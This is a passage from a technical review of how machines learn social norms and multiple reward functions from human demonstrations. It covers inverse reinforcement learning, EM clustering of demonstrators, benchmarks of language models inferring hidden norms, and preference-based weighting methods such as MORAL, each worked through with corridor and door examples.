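Estimating skill makes most sense when the measure of success doesn't depend on what other people do. Lunar Lander has a score, and the engineers could count how often each demonstrator drops the linen. Collisions are a worse measure, because right-keepers who mostly meet left-keepers will bump into more people than left-keepers do, however skilfully they walk.

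### What several experts add

More demonstrators do help with a different weakness of IRL. Even if one person behaves perfectly, many rewards explain the behaviour equally well. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider experts who maximize reward plus a bonus, of size λ, for keeping their choices varied. If such an expert follows policy π, then for any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

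r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

makes π the best policy, where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The recordings leave v entirely open, so there is one unknown number per state.

Suppose a second expert has the same reward but works in a building where actions have different effects, or discounts the future differently. The formula holds for each expert with their own v, and both versions must give the same reward for every state and action. This gives a system of linear equations with 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. Rolland and colleagues proved that the reward is determined, up to an added constant, exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank 2|S| − 1.

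If both experts share the same corridor and the same discount factor, the two halves of the matrix differ only in sign. Its rank is therefore at most |S|, which is too low whenever there is more than one state. Recording 100 like-minded demonstrators in one corridor thus reveals no more about the reward than recording one of them very thoroughly. Recording people in a second building may help, but no number of experts will determine the reward if the state includes something that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the hour of the day.

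All of this assumes that the experts want the same thing. If people acted perfectly, opposite choices by two otherwise similar people would disprove that assumption, because in this model each reward has only one best policy in a given environment. But IRLEED allows for imperfect people, whose opposite choices could come from one shared reward and a large bias, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether they want different things.

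### Approval and punishment as evidence

Other people's reactions can help distinguish a norm from a private habit. People are usually indifferent when someone departs from another person's habit, but they may frown when someone breaks a norm. Suppose that people frown at 30 percent of norm violations, and at 2 percent of harmless acts because they are in a bad mood. One frown at an unusual act then multiplies the odds that there is a norm against it by 15. Each time the act passes without a frown, the odds are multiplied by 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71, so ten such acts in a row cut the odds by a factor of almost 30. In a well-behaved community, however, there may be few violations to observe.

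People can also reveal a norm without anyone being punished, by passing up something they want. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a learner based on this idea and placed it in a simulated orchard next to a river. Agents earn reward by eating apples, which regrow more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Some agents have the role of cleaner or farmer, and parts of the orchard belong to particular agents. When an agent walks around a ripe apple on someone else's land, the learner gets some evidence of a rule.

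The learner considers 68 possible rules, each a prohibition or an obligation. After each step it updates its belief in each rule ν separately, by Bayes' rule:

new P(ν) ∝ P(observed actions | ν) × old P(ν).

The learner calculates the middle term by planning what the other agents would do if they wanted apples but followed ν. It assumes throughout that everyone knows and follows the same rules.

With three experienced agents practising five norms, the learner picked up most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods based on trial and error needed millions. By the end it had found 83 percent of the real norms on average, but only 32 percent of the norms it inferred were real. Some of the false ones were variants of real norms, with a different threshold for how dirty the river could get. Others were what Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example,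 the learner inferred that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55 percent dirty, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty.

The learner also made the reverse mistake. The farmer had a duty to pay the cleaner in apples, but had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to do it and often failed. The learner's confidence in that norm reached only 0.4 on average, probably because it treated the failed attempts as evidence against the duty.

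Another experiment had no experienced agents, only three learners who started with little belief in any norm. Each regularly sampled a set of norms from its own beliefs and followed them for a while, and the others treated its behaviour as evidence. Some agents came to believe in a norm before others did, but after 300 steps the group agreed on several norms, many of which served no purpose. The agents converged because each took the others' tentative behaviour for a settled custom, which may be a reasonable way to establish a convention. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan present this as evidence that groups can converge even when their beliefs about the norms differ at first, but none of the three learners began with a firm belief in a rule that another rejected.

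In the corridor, a learner that assumes everyone shares the same norms would conclude that there is no norm about sides, although all 100 people follow one. Suppose each walker goes left with probability 0.9 under a keep-left norm and 0.5 without a norm. Each of the 60 left-keepers then multiplies the odds of a keep-left norm by 1.8, and each of the 40 right-keepers multiplies them by 0.2. Together they reduce the odds by a factor of more than a trillion. The odds of a keep-right norm fall even further. At least 74 people would have to keep left before the evidence favoured a keep-left norm. The learner could do better if the staff of the two wings wore different uniforms, because its rules can depend on an agent's visible role.

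### Newcomers and hidden norms

Two recent benchmarks test whether large language models can learn norms from other agents' reactions. Both use arbitrary norms, so a model can't succeed by reproducing familiar ones.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a newcomer in a simple simulated café with other agents. The newcomer has an errand, such as taking a seat and then leaving, but doesn't know the local norm, which is one of 50. The norm might forbid a certain door, require everyone to walk clockwise, or make the queue bend to the left. Agents can physically break the norm, but a red X immediately appears on the offender, visible to everyone. After 200 steps of learning, the newcomer runs new errands in the same café and in an unfamiliar place, such as a bank. It succeeds only if it finishes the errand without ever breaking the norm, which the shortest route always does.

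Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven language models tested, succeeded in 55.3 percent of trials in the café and 51.3 percent in unfamiliar places. In the café, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0 percent of trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0 percent. Opus 5 completed 95.7 percent of its goals in the café, so carrying out the errands was rarely its problem. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 90.7 percent of the time when the researchers told it the rule, so following a known norm was not the main problem either.

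The models learned mostly from being punished themselves, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others go unpunished. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly treated staying away from members of other groups as a rule. It kept this rule after seeing others break it 173 times without a penalty, and dropped it only after being penalized itself. Every violation in NormGym brings an X, so one unpunished case should have been enough to reject the rule. Extra training of a small model raised its success on new norms from zero to at most 13.7 percent, but it still hardly learned from watching others.

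Li and colleagues also tested whether a consistent but irrelevant behaviour would mislead a model. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents a habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after each step. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms. It did worse on the other two, which both forbade a door, and in one of these it misinterpreted the pauses as a custom about queueing and giving way. This is a fairly good result, but it covers only norms that the model already handled perfectly. The models' written beliefs in the main test look worse, since 43 percent of the rules that Opus 5 listed at the end of learning were neither stated nor implied by the real norm.

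Irrelevant behaviour did more damage in the second benchmark. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a small language model, the newcomer, discusses difficult exam questions with two others, the insiders. The insiders follow a hidden norm about how to write, such as including a lightning symbol or replacing "and" with a made-up word. They share their reasoning if the newcomer's message follows the norm and otherwise answer "No response." The benchmark has 48 norms. In some discussions, mainly the early ones, the newcomer only watches.

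With only a memory of past discussions, the newcomer mostly failed to learn the norms, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 percent. Wynn and colleagues then added a separate component that rewrites the newcomer's messages to fit the norm. The simplest version did best, with an average compliance of 61 percent. It edits a message to resemble the insiders' messages without stating any rule. Norms that required adding a symbol or phrase were much easier than norms that required a word to appear an exact number of times.

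Next, the researchers gave individual insiders personal quirks that had no effect on whether anyone answered. The newcomers copied these too, and the ones that followed the real norm best generally copied the most. In one case the norm was to include a lightning symbol, but the component's description of it also included a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as requirements. Versions designed to attend to refusals copied the quirks somewhat less, but they didn't solve the problem.

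In a last experiment, the newcomer had to stay under 200 words, so copying some insiders' habits, such as opening with a sonnet, left fewer words for everything else. Wynn and colleagues contrast the models with preschool children, who copy pointless actions less when copying has a drawback. The models did not become more selective. When the strongest model did the rewriting, both accuracy and compliance fell by more than half.

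A refusal doesn't reveal which part of a message was at fault, so the newcomer may not be able to separate a norm from a quirk just by watching. It could instead experiment by copying all four behaviours and then leaving out one at a time. Four messages would show which behaviours the insiders cared about. None of the components plans such tests.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) is another benchmark, and it measures whether models apply norms they probably already know. It tested three models in 550 simulated everyday scenes, some of which involve waiting in a queue or giving priority to an older person. Without a reminder, the models reached their goals 67.4 percent of the time but respected the relevant norm only 24.7 percent of the time. Reminders helped, which suggests that many of the failures happened because the models didn't notice that a norm applied. The benchmark treats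 queueing and deference to age as separate tasks, each with one right answer, so it does not cover the conflict between them at the robot's door.

### Two groups with opposite norms

None of these tests includes two groups that enforce opposite norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan build a shared set of norms into the learner, and Wynn and colleagues use a single community with a stable order. NormGym comes closest with rules that treat groups differently, such as one that requires orange agents to leave by the left door and green agents by the bottom door. But the whole community enforces that rule, so an orange agent who leaves by the left door breaks nobody's norm. Li and colleagues leave communities with multiple norms to future work.

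If people in the corridor frown whenever the robot breaks their own norm, 40 percent of the people it meets will frown when it keeps left and 60 percent when it keeps right. A learner that assumes there is one norm and that frowns are somewhat unreliable could infer that the norm is to keep left and that the frowns at left-keeping are mistakes.

To tell a conflict of norms from mistakes, the robot would need to notice who is frowning. If the frowns were mistakes, the same person would sometimes frown at it for keeping left and sometimes for keeping right, whereas with two norms each person always objects to the same choice. NormGym's red X marks the offender but not the person who objected, so besides adding a second norm, NormGym would have to show the learner who gave each X.

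## Recovering several policies from unlabelled demonstrators

When engineers know who made each recording, they can learn a separate reward for each demonstrator, as MORAL does. Often they don't know, or have too few recordings of each person to learn much. They can then try to group recordings that seem to follow the same norms, and learn a reward and a policy for each group.

The problem is circular, because sorting the recordings requires knowing each group's policy, and learning the policies requires knowing which recordings belong together. Expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical method for data with missing labels, starts from a guess and then alternates between improving the sorting and improving the policies.

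### Sorting and learning in turn

*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) applied EM to inverse reinforcement learning. Engineers first choose the number of groups, K. Each group j has reward weights θⱼ, which determine its policy πⱼ, and a share ρⱼ of all the recordings. The weights and shares start out random, and the method then repeats two steps.

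The E step (for "expectation") calculates the probability zᵢⱼ that recording i came from group j:

zᵢⱼ = ρⱼ × Π πⱼ(a | s) / Z.

The product Π runs over every situation s and action a in the recording, and Z makes the probabilities for each recording add up to one. Suppose two equally large groups go left with probability 0.9 and 0.1, and a recording shows someone going left at three meetings and right at one. The first group would produce this sequence with probability 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729, and the second with probability 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009. The recording therefore belongs to the first group with probability 0.0729/0.0738, or about 0.988.

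The M ("maximization") step updates the groups. The new share ρⱼ is the average of zᵢⱼ over all recordings. To find the new θⱼ, the method runs IRL on all the recordings, weighting each by zᵢⱼ, so the recording above has weight 0.988 for the first group and 0.012 for the second. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used a form of IRL that looks for the reward weights that make the recorded actions most probable, but other forms work too.

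EM can recover quickly from a poor initial guess. Suppose each of 100 demonstrators meets four people, and that 60 always go left and 40 always go right. The initial guess is two equal groups, one going left with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. The first E step assigns those who go left to the first group with probability 0.84, and those who go right with probability 0.16. In this simple case, the M step only calculates each group's weighted share of left turns, which gives 0.88 and 0.23. After the next E step, every demonstrator is assigned to the correct group with a probability above 99 percent.

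This works only if each recording contains enough evidence. With one meeting per person, a single group whose members each behave inconsistently explains a 60–40 split as well as two groups do. A two-group model has three unknowns, the probability of the behaviour in each group and the share of people in one group, and estimating them requires at least three meetings per person. The door case is harder because only encounters where the older person arrives second are informative. If those make up a quarter of encounters, 32 percent of people recorded four times will provide no evidence.

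Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tested the method on a small grid with puddles. One simulated expert walked around the puddles and another ignored them. Given 12 recordings and allowed five groups, EM found two distinct policies and three copies of them. It sorted the clear recordings correctly and divided the ambiguous ones between groups.

In a second test, one person drove a simulated car in four styles. For example, "safe" meant avoiding collisions and staying on the road, while "nasty" meant hitting every car without regard for staying on the road. The learner then imitated a new drive in one of the styles. It earned more reward, by that style's standard, than a learner that pooled all the drives or one that ignored the earlier drives. This is good evidence that pooling wastes information, though four styles acted out by one person are probably easier to separate than the habits of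 four real drivers.

To decide how to act, the learner in this study merges the groups' rewards again, weighting each by the probability that the current person belongs to that group. This maximizes expected reward when the only uncertainty is what one person wants. After three lefts and a right, the merged reward is almost entirely the left-keepers' reward. But when the robot meets a stranger, it knows only that the groups make up 60 and 40 percent of people. With rewards of +1 and −1 for going left, the merged reward is again 0.2, the same as without sorting the recordings. Separating the norms therefore helps only if the robot can also choose which one to act on.

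### The starting point

EM starts from a guess and improves it, but from some guesses it never reaches a good solution. If both groups in the corridor start with the same policy, EM splits each recording evenly between them, both groups learn to go left 60 percent of the time, and nothing changes after that. Random starts avoid this problem but can lead to others. For example, one group may combine two norms while two other groups both learn a third.

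In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) proposed a better way to initialize EM. Their method first groups the recordings by their feature counts, using an ordinary clustering algorithm that does not use rewards. It then fits an initial reward to each cluster and runs EM as usual.

They tested this on randomly generated grids with lanes of three materials, where each simulated walker preferred one material. EM needed an average of 17.2 rounds from a random start and 3.4 from the better one. The error in sorting the recordings fell from 0.13 to 0.03. The error in the learned rewards, measured by how much worse the resulting policies did under the true rewards, fell from 6.75 to 3.70, close to the 3.65 they got when they told the program which recordings belonged together.

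The good and bad solutions predicted new recordings almost equally well, so engineers who judge a grouping only by how well it fits the data may not notice that it has mixed up the norms.

Snoswell and colleagues proved that their starting point is close to a solution where EM would settle if typical recordings from different groups are far enough apart in their features. That condition is plausible for left-keepers and right-keepers, but it did not hold for taxi trips in Porto, Portugal, where they tried the method on a map of 292,604 road segments. Their starting point still reduced the number of rounds from 3.3 to 1.2, but did not improve the fit, and a simpler version of it saved no time. Nobody knows the true groups in the Porto data, so the experiment can't show whether the method found them.

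### How many groups

The engineers may not know how many norms there are. One solution is to let the number grow with the evidence, using a model called a Dirichlet process. Its sorting rule has the name "Chinese restaurant process", because it resembles customers who tend to join the busier tables but sometimes start a new one. In the version that Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021) use in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the method takes one recording out of M and, before looking at its content, gives it these probabilities:

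P(joins group k) = Mₖ / (M − 1 + α)

P(starts a new group) = α / (M − 1 + α).

Here Mₖ is the number of other recordings in group k, and α is a positive number that sets how readily new groups form. The method then multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the recording under that group's policy, as in the E step.

Suppose the method has sorted 99 people into 60 left-keepers and 39 right-keepers, and α is 1. The last person has a prior probability of 0.60 of joining the left-keepers, 0.39 of joining the right-keepers and 0.01 of starting a new group. She stops and waits when she meets someone. Each existing policy gives waiting a probability of 0.05, while a new, untrained policy gives left, right and waiting equal probability. If she waits at her only recorded meeting, the probability of a new group is 6 percent, so the method will probably treat her behaviour as a lapse by a left-keeper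 or right-keeper. If she has four recorded meetings and waits at all of them, the probability of a new group is 95 percent. The method can therefore give a rare norm its own group, but only if the norm's followers appear often enough in the recordings.

Someone still has to use judgement to choose α. With α = 1, the rule divides 100 people into about five groups on average before using any data on their behaviour. Bighashdel and colleagues got the best results with α between 0.5 and 1 in a simulated world with three true rewards. Smaller values gave too few groups and larger values too many, and both made the learned policies worse. Fixing the number of groups at two or five when the true number was different also made the policies worse.

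Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, had earlier compared a Dirichlet process with EM on recordings of three simulated drivers. They measured how much value each learned policy lost under the driver's own reward. With a maximum of three groups, the correct number, EM found only 2.2 on average and lost 4.53. With a maximum of six, it found 3.1 and lost 0.89. The Dirichlet process lost about 0.35. Learning from each recording separately lost 0.52, less than EM lost with either maximum. EM's poor result with the correct maximum suggests that it was getting stuck in poor local optima and that extra groups helped it escape them.

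### Shared values, separate weights

All these methods learn a reward for each group from a shared list of features, but the resulting weights may be hard to interpret. Two papers by overlapping teams instead describe each group by how much it cares about a few named values, such as safety or comfort. The first is Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*.

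The model has two layers. The first is a "grounding", shared by everyone, that scores each option on each value. The second is a "value system", a list of positive weights, one per value, that add up to one. Each group has its own value system, and its reward for an option is the weighted sum of the option's scores. Two groups can therefore agree on which of two train journeys is more comfortable and still disagree on which to take.

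The method learns from two kinds of comparison, one about which option a person prefers overall and the other about which option better serves a particular value. It uses a form of EM that assigns each person entirely to the group that best predicts their choices, then adjusts the weights and the grounding. Three measures describe the result:

- Coherence is the average share of comparisons about a particular value that the grounding gets right.
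- Representativeness is the average share of each person's overall choices that their group's reward gets right.
- Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups would choose differently.

Adding groups usually raises representativeness, because each person has more groups to choose from, but lowers conciseness, because some groups become near-duplicates. The 2025 paper looks for the highest ratio of conciseness to (1 − representativeness), with coherence as high as possible.

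The data came from a survey in which 388 people in Switzerland each chose between two train routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that the relevant values were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They generated the comparisons about each value themselves, for example by counting the faster route as more time-efficient, so the perfect coherence they report is little evidence that real travellers agree on what the values mean.

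A single set of weights for everyone predicted 80.7 percent of choices, and separate weights for three groups predicted 84.5 percent. The largest group, with about 262 people, gave comfort a weight of 0.92. Another 88 people cared mostly about time, and 38 mostly about cost. People in the time group were on business trips more than twice as often as the average traveller, and those in the cost group were nearly twice as likely to be going shopping. The method did not use trip purpose to form the groups, so these differences are some evidence that the groups are meaningful.

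However, three groups give only about one extra correct prediction for every three travellers. The researchers also chose the number of groups themselves. The algorithm always used as many groups as they allowed, up to 12, and its own ratio was best with two. They preferred three because two hardly improved on one.

The "comfort" score may also reflect more than comfort. A route counted as more comfortable than another if it had both fewer changes and a shorter wait between trains. In the 28 percent of cases where one route had fewer changes but the other had a shorter wait, nothing constrained how the network scored comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that this is why the single set of weights relied almost entirely on comfort.

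A further test suggests that the travellers may have disagreed less than they appeared to. A single reward for everyone, not restricted to a weighted sum of recognizable values, matched 96.4 percent of choices. Some of that may be memorization, since no two travellers saw the same pair of trips. But some of the apparent difference in values could be a shared preference that three simple scores can't capture. For example, everybody might accept one change to save an hour but not to save five minutes.

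### From choices to policies

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to tasks that involve a sequence of actions. The grounding becomes a list of rewards R(s, a), one for each value, and group l's weights Wₗ combine them into that group's reward, Wₗ · R(s, a). The program learns a single policy that takes the weights as an input, so entering a group's weights produces that group's policy.

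The 2025 method learns a reward from a fixed set of comparisons. In a simulated building fire, that reward predicted 91.5 percent of the agents' choices, but ordinary reinforcement learning on it produced useless policies. The reward was mostly right about the courses of action in the data but wrong about others that the policy tried. The new method keeps asking the agents to compare courses of action that its current policies produce, so it can correct such errors.

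The fire scenario had 15 simulated firefighters with five different sets of weights on two values, "professionalism" and "proximity" (saving lives at all costs). The new method found four or five groups in each of ten runs, and its representativeness was 96.8 percent. The largest loss from using its groups' policies instead of the best policy for a given set of weights averaged 0.17, compared with 1.24 for an earlier method and about 47 for the 2025 method.

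A driving task was harder. It had 28 simulated agents with 14 different sets of weights on achievement, safety and comfort. The method found four to six groups and predicted 90.8 percent of choices. Merging 14 sets of weights into so few groups may be reasonable when many of them lead to similar choices, but the groups then summarize the population and don't capture every agent's values.

Fewer than half of the policies learned for the groups in the fire task were exactly Pareto-optimal by the true values, although most came close. Sometimes two groups with different weights ended up with the same policy. Both tasks used simulated agents whose choices came from weighted sums of shared values, so the results show that the method can recover such a structure, but not that people's choices have it.

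Both papers assume that people nearly agree on what each value means. This assumption suits a conflict of priority at the door, because the engineers could define one value as deference to age and another as order of arrival, and let the groups weight them differently. It suits a conflict of content less well. If 60 people think waving an older person ahead is courteous and 40 think it is insulting, no shared score for courtesy can agree with more than 60 percent of them on average. Low coherence would alert the engineers to the problem, but they would have to know what the disagreement was about to replace courtesy with two narrower values.

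### Learning from anonymous answers

The value-system methods also need data that links each person's answers together, with or without names, so that they can assign that person to a group. Many datasets lack these links, either to protect privacy or because nobody kept them.

One way to use anonymous answers is to learn a collection of rewards so that, for every pair of options, the share of rewards that score the first option higher matches the share of people who prefer it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) call this "pairwise calibration" in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. In the corridor, 60 percent of the rewards would score left higher and 40 percent would score right higher, and each reward would produce its own policy.

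The collection can be quite small. Suppose k people drawn at random each supply one reward. If a share p of the population prefers the first of two options, the expected squared error in the collection's share is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 rewards that is at most 0.01, so the typical error is at most ten percentage points. Because this bound holds for every pair of options, at least one set of 25 rewards must have an average squared error of at most 0.01 over all the pairs.

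A collection of rewards can be well calibrated on average and still lack one that represents a minority's norm. If 3 percent of people hold some norm, a random draw of 25 people misses all of them 47 percent of the time. Missing them hardly changes the average error, because the collection is wrong about only 3 percent of the population, and only on the comparisons where that norm matters.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) presents P3L, a method that looks for the main directions in which preferences vary instead of a set of complete rewards. A neural network turns each recorded course of action τ into a list of numbers φ(τ). For each comparison, P3L subtracts the rejected option's list from the preferred option's. It then applies principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions along which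 data vary most, to these differences.

In the corridor, one direction might run from right to left. Suppose each answer favouring left counts as +1 along it and each answer favouring right as −1. A 60–40 split then gives a variance of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, while a 97–3 split gives only 0.12. A norm that few people dissent from therefore produces a weak direction, which engineers could lose if they keep only the strongest ones.

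P3L then adapts to a new user by asking for some comparisons. It keeps both ends of each direction as candidate rewards, and gives each candidate i the weight

kᵢ ∝ exp(average of log σ(wᵢ · (φ(preferred) − φ(rejected)))),

where wᵢ is the direction and σ is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to a difference in scores. Someone who always chooses left gives the left end of the direction a weight of 0.73 and the right end 0.27, if these are the only candidates. The combined reward favours left, and the program trains a policy to maximize it. Because the formula uses an average, ten consistent answers produce the same weights as one, though they make the result less sensitive to a single slip.

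Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on simulated control tasks, including a highway where the objectives are to drive fast, stay in the right-hand lane and avoid collisions. They report that it predicted new users' preferences more accurately than Variational Preference Learning, an earlier method that requires each answer to be labelled with the person who gave it, and that it took much less computation to train. The resulting policies were only competitive with the earlier method's.

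A pairwise calibrated collection of rewards describes a population, but doesn't indicate which reward suits the person in front of the robot. P3L can adapt to that person, but only after they answer questions, which is easier to arrange with a nurse who uses the corridor every day than with a visitor.

Anonymous answers also don't show which norms the same person holds. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer keeping left, 60 prefer order of arrival, and each comparison concerns only one of these norms. The answers would be the same whether 20 people preferred both, or 60, or any number in between. A collection of rewards could therefore match all the percentages and still include combinations of norms that nobody holds. P3L is less exposed to this problem because each user answers questions about their own preferences.

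### People who fit no group

A method that knows who gave each answer can also fit a small group poorly. Suppose people's answers follow their own norms 90 percent of the time. Two large groups disagree with each other on 40 percent of comparisons, and a small third group disagrees with the nearer of them on 20 percent. If the small group shares the nearer group's reward, that reward will predict 74 percent of the small group's choices. Giving the small group its own reward raises this to 90 percent but lowers conciseness from 0.4 to 0.2.

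Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) minimise (1 − representativeness)/(1 + conciseness). Giving the third group its own reward improves that score only if the group includes more than about 10 percent of the population. Under the ratio in the 2025 paper, no minority would be large enough. The algorithms only approximate these scores, and the 2025 one tends to use every group it can. But an engineer who used either score to choose the number of groups would favour large groups without deciding to. Reporting the worst-served person's fit alongside the average would at least make that preference visible.

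People who combine norms pose a different problem, because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly. Two norms with two versions each allow four combinations, and ten such norms allow 1,024, so 100 demonstrators would leave most combinations without any data. This is a problem for methods that give each combination its own group. Weights on shared values, or P3L's directions, should work better because they need only about one number per norm for each person.

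Someone may also follow different norms at different times. Suppose the nurse who follows the custom of each wing has two unlabelled meetings in each. The E step then gives her a probability of exactly one half of belonging to each of the two groups, which go left with probability 0.9 and 0.1. This looks like doubt about her group, although she follows both norms perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) presents a model in which a demonstrator can switch between rewards partway through a recording. Its example is a driver who means to take the highway to lunch but changes route when a toll comes into effect. The same model could represent the nurse's behaviour.

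The groups may not correspond to any that people recognize. In the Swiss survey, each traveller answered all nine questions with one trip in mind, so the data can't separate people who value speed from people who were travelling on business. The same person might belong to the cost group when travelling on a Saturday. A taxi driver in Porto may choose a cheap route because the passenger asked for it, in which case the clusters describe trips more than drivers.

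EM also doesn't distinguish a norm from a shared habit, so it groups the 40 right-keepers into one cluster whether or not they expect each other to keep right. The engineers could show each demonstrator the policy the program learned for their group, and ask whether they behave that way and whether they would expect others to. If many of the 40 said yes to the first question and no to the second, the program would have found a shared habit but not a norm.

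## Learning one reward per demonstrator and asking how to weigh them

Separating the norms in a set of recordings doesn't determine how much each should count when the robot acts. To set these weights, Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) proposed Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning (MORAL). The method first learns a separate reward function from each demonstrator. It then trains a policy on a weighted sum of those rewards, and occasionally shows a person two examples of the policy's behaviour and asks which is better. The answers gradually determine the weights.

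An earlier version, *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peschl, 2021), did not ask such questions. It trained a simulated robot in a burning warehouse to stand on a particular tile, a goal written by hand, and to pick up lost workers, a norm learned from ten human demonstrations. Peschl set the weight between the two by hand and assumed that the demonstrated norms were consistent with each other. MORAL requires neither a hand-set weight nor consistent norms.

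### A reward from each demonstrator

The first stage uses adversarial IRL, which trains two programs against each other. One is a policy π that imitates the demonstrator. The other, the discriminator, looks at an action a in a state s and estimates the probability that it came from the demonstrator and not from the policy:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

Here f is a neural network trained to make the discriminator more accurate. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which is highest when the discriminator classifies the policy's actions as the demonstrator's. Substituting the formula for D gives f(s, a) − log π(a | s), the score f plus a bonus for unpredictability. Adversarial IRL is therefore a form of maximum entropy IRL, but it needs no hand-made list of features.

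If training succeeds completely, the discriminator does no better than chance, so D is one half everywhere and f(s, a) = log π(a | s). For a demonstrator who keeps left nine times in ten, f is log 0.9, or −0.11, for left and log 0.1, or −2.30, for right. MORAL saves f as that demonstrator's reward and repeats the procedure for the next one.

Rewards learned separately can have very different scales, so MORAL divides each one by the absolute value of the total reward that the policy imitating that demonstrator receives under it.

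### Updating the weights

The second stage keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights. At the start, all nonnegative weights whose squares add up to at most one are equally likely. The program trains the policy for a while on the rewards, combined using the average weights, then asks a person to compare two trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions produced by the policy. It uses the answer to update the distribution by Bayes' rule, then resumes training with the new average weights.

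The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of each answer, with each trajectory's weighted sum of rewards as its score.

Suppose there are two rewards. The weight on the first is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, each equally likely, and the second gets the rest. One trajectory scores 2 on the first reward and 0 on the second, and the other scores 0 and 2. The person prefers the first trajectory.

| Weight on first reward | Difference in weighted score | Probability of this answer | Updated probability of the weight |
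|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.2 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.51 |

The last column is the third column divided by its sum, 1.5. The average weight on the first reward rises from 0.50 to 0.61, and a second answer of the same kind would raise it to 0.68.

The scale of the rewards also matters. If the trajectories in this example had scored (20, 0) and (0, 20), a single answer would have cut the probability of the weight 0.2 to about four in a million. One careless answer could then rule out the right weights almost permanently.

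The program that Peschl and colleagues ran replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with the simpler min(1, exp(difference in weighted score)), which makes the distribution easier to estimate. The same answer then gives the three weights probabilities of 0.13, 0.43 and 0.43. The answer makes weights that predicted the opposite less likely, but doesn't distinguish 0.5 from 0.8.

### Choosing what to ask

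People have limited patience, so MORAL looks for informative questions. It gives each pair of trajectories, τ₁ and τ₂, the score

min(average of 1 − P(τ₁ preferred), average of 1 − P(τ₂ preferred)),

where the averages run over the current distribution of weights. A pair scores well if either answer would take a lot of probability away from weights that predicted the other one. Researchers call this rule volume removal. Searching all possible pairs would take too long, so the program considers only pairs that its current policy happens to produce, and asks about the best one it has seen since the last question.

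Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that volume removal has a flaw. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two averages add up to one, so no pair can score more than one half. Two identical trajectories reach that maximum, although the answer would be worthless. The rule also favours nearly identical pairs, such as a robot arm moving at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

Bıyık and colleagues recommend choosing the question with the largest expected information gain. This is the program's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain given the person's weights. In the example above, the two answers are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the weights would leave 0.85 bits on average, so the expected gain is about 0.15 bits. A question about two identical trajectories has an expected gain of zero. People who tried both kinds of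 question, in simulations and with a real robot, found those chosen by information gain easier to answer. The program can use the same calculation to stop asking when the best remaining question would provide too little information to justify the effort.

MORAL may have avoided the flaw by accident. Its simpler formula gives both answers to a question about identical trajectories probability 1, so the pair scores zero. This helps only if the program also uses that formula to choose questions, not just to update the weights.

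Carefully chosen questions can also help less when they concern morals. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who changed their minds during the questioning, reasoned in ways the learner's model could not represent, or answered inconsistently. Chosen questions still beat random ones when these problems were small. When preferences changed drastically and each case had many features, the chosen questions did no better than random ones, and sometimes worse, because the program had chosen them based on outdated answers. A nurse who has never thought about who should go through a door first could easily change her mind partway through 25 questions.

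### What a weighted sum of rewards favours

Peschl and colleagues describe the resulting policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the policy produces trajectory τ with probability π(τ) and a demonstrator produces it with probability p(τ), the divergence is

D(π‖p) = Σ π(τ) log(π(τ)/p(τ)).

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it is not symmetric. It is infinite if the robot does something the demonstrator never does, but only log 2, or about 0.69, if the robot leaves out something the demonstrator does half the time.

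The paper's Theorem 3.1 concerns weights that are not negative and add up to one. It states that the policy that maximizes the weighted sum of rewards, plus the bonus for unpredictability, is the policy that minimizes

w₁D(π‖p₁) + w₂D(π‖p₂) + ...,

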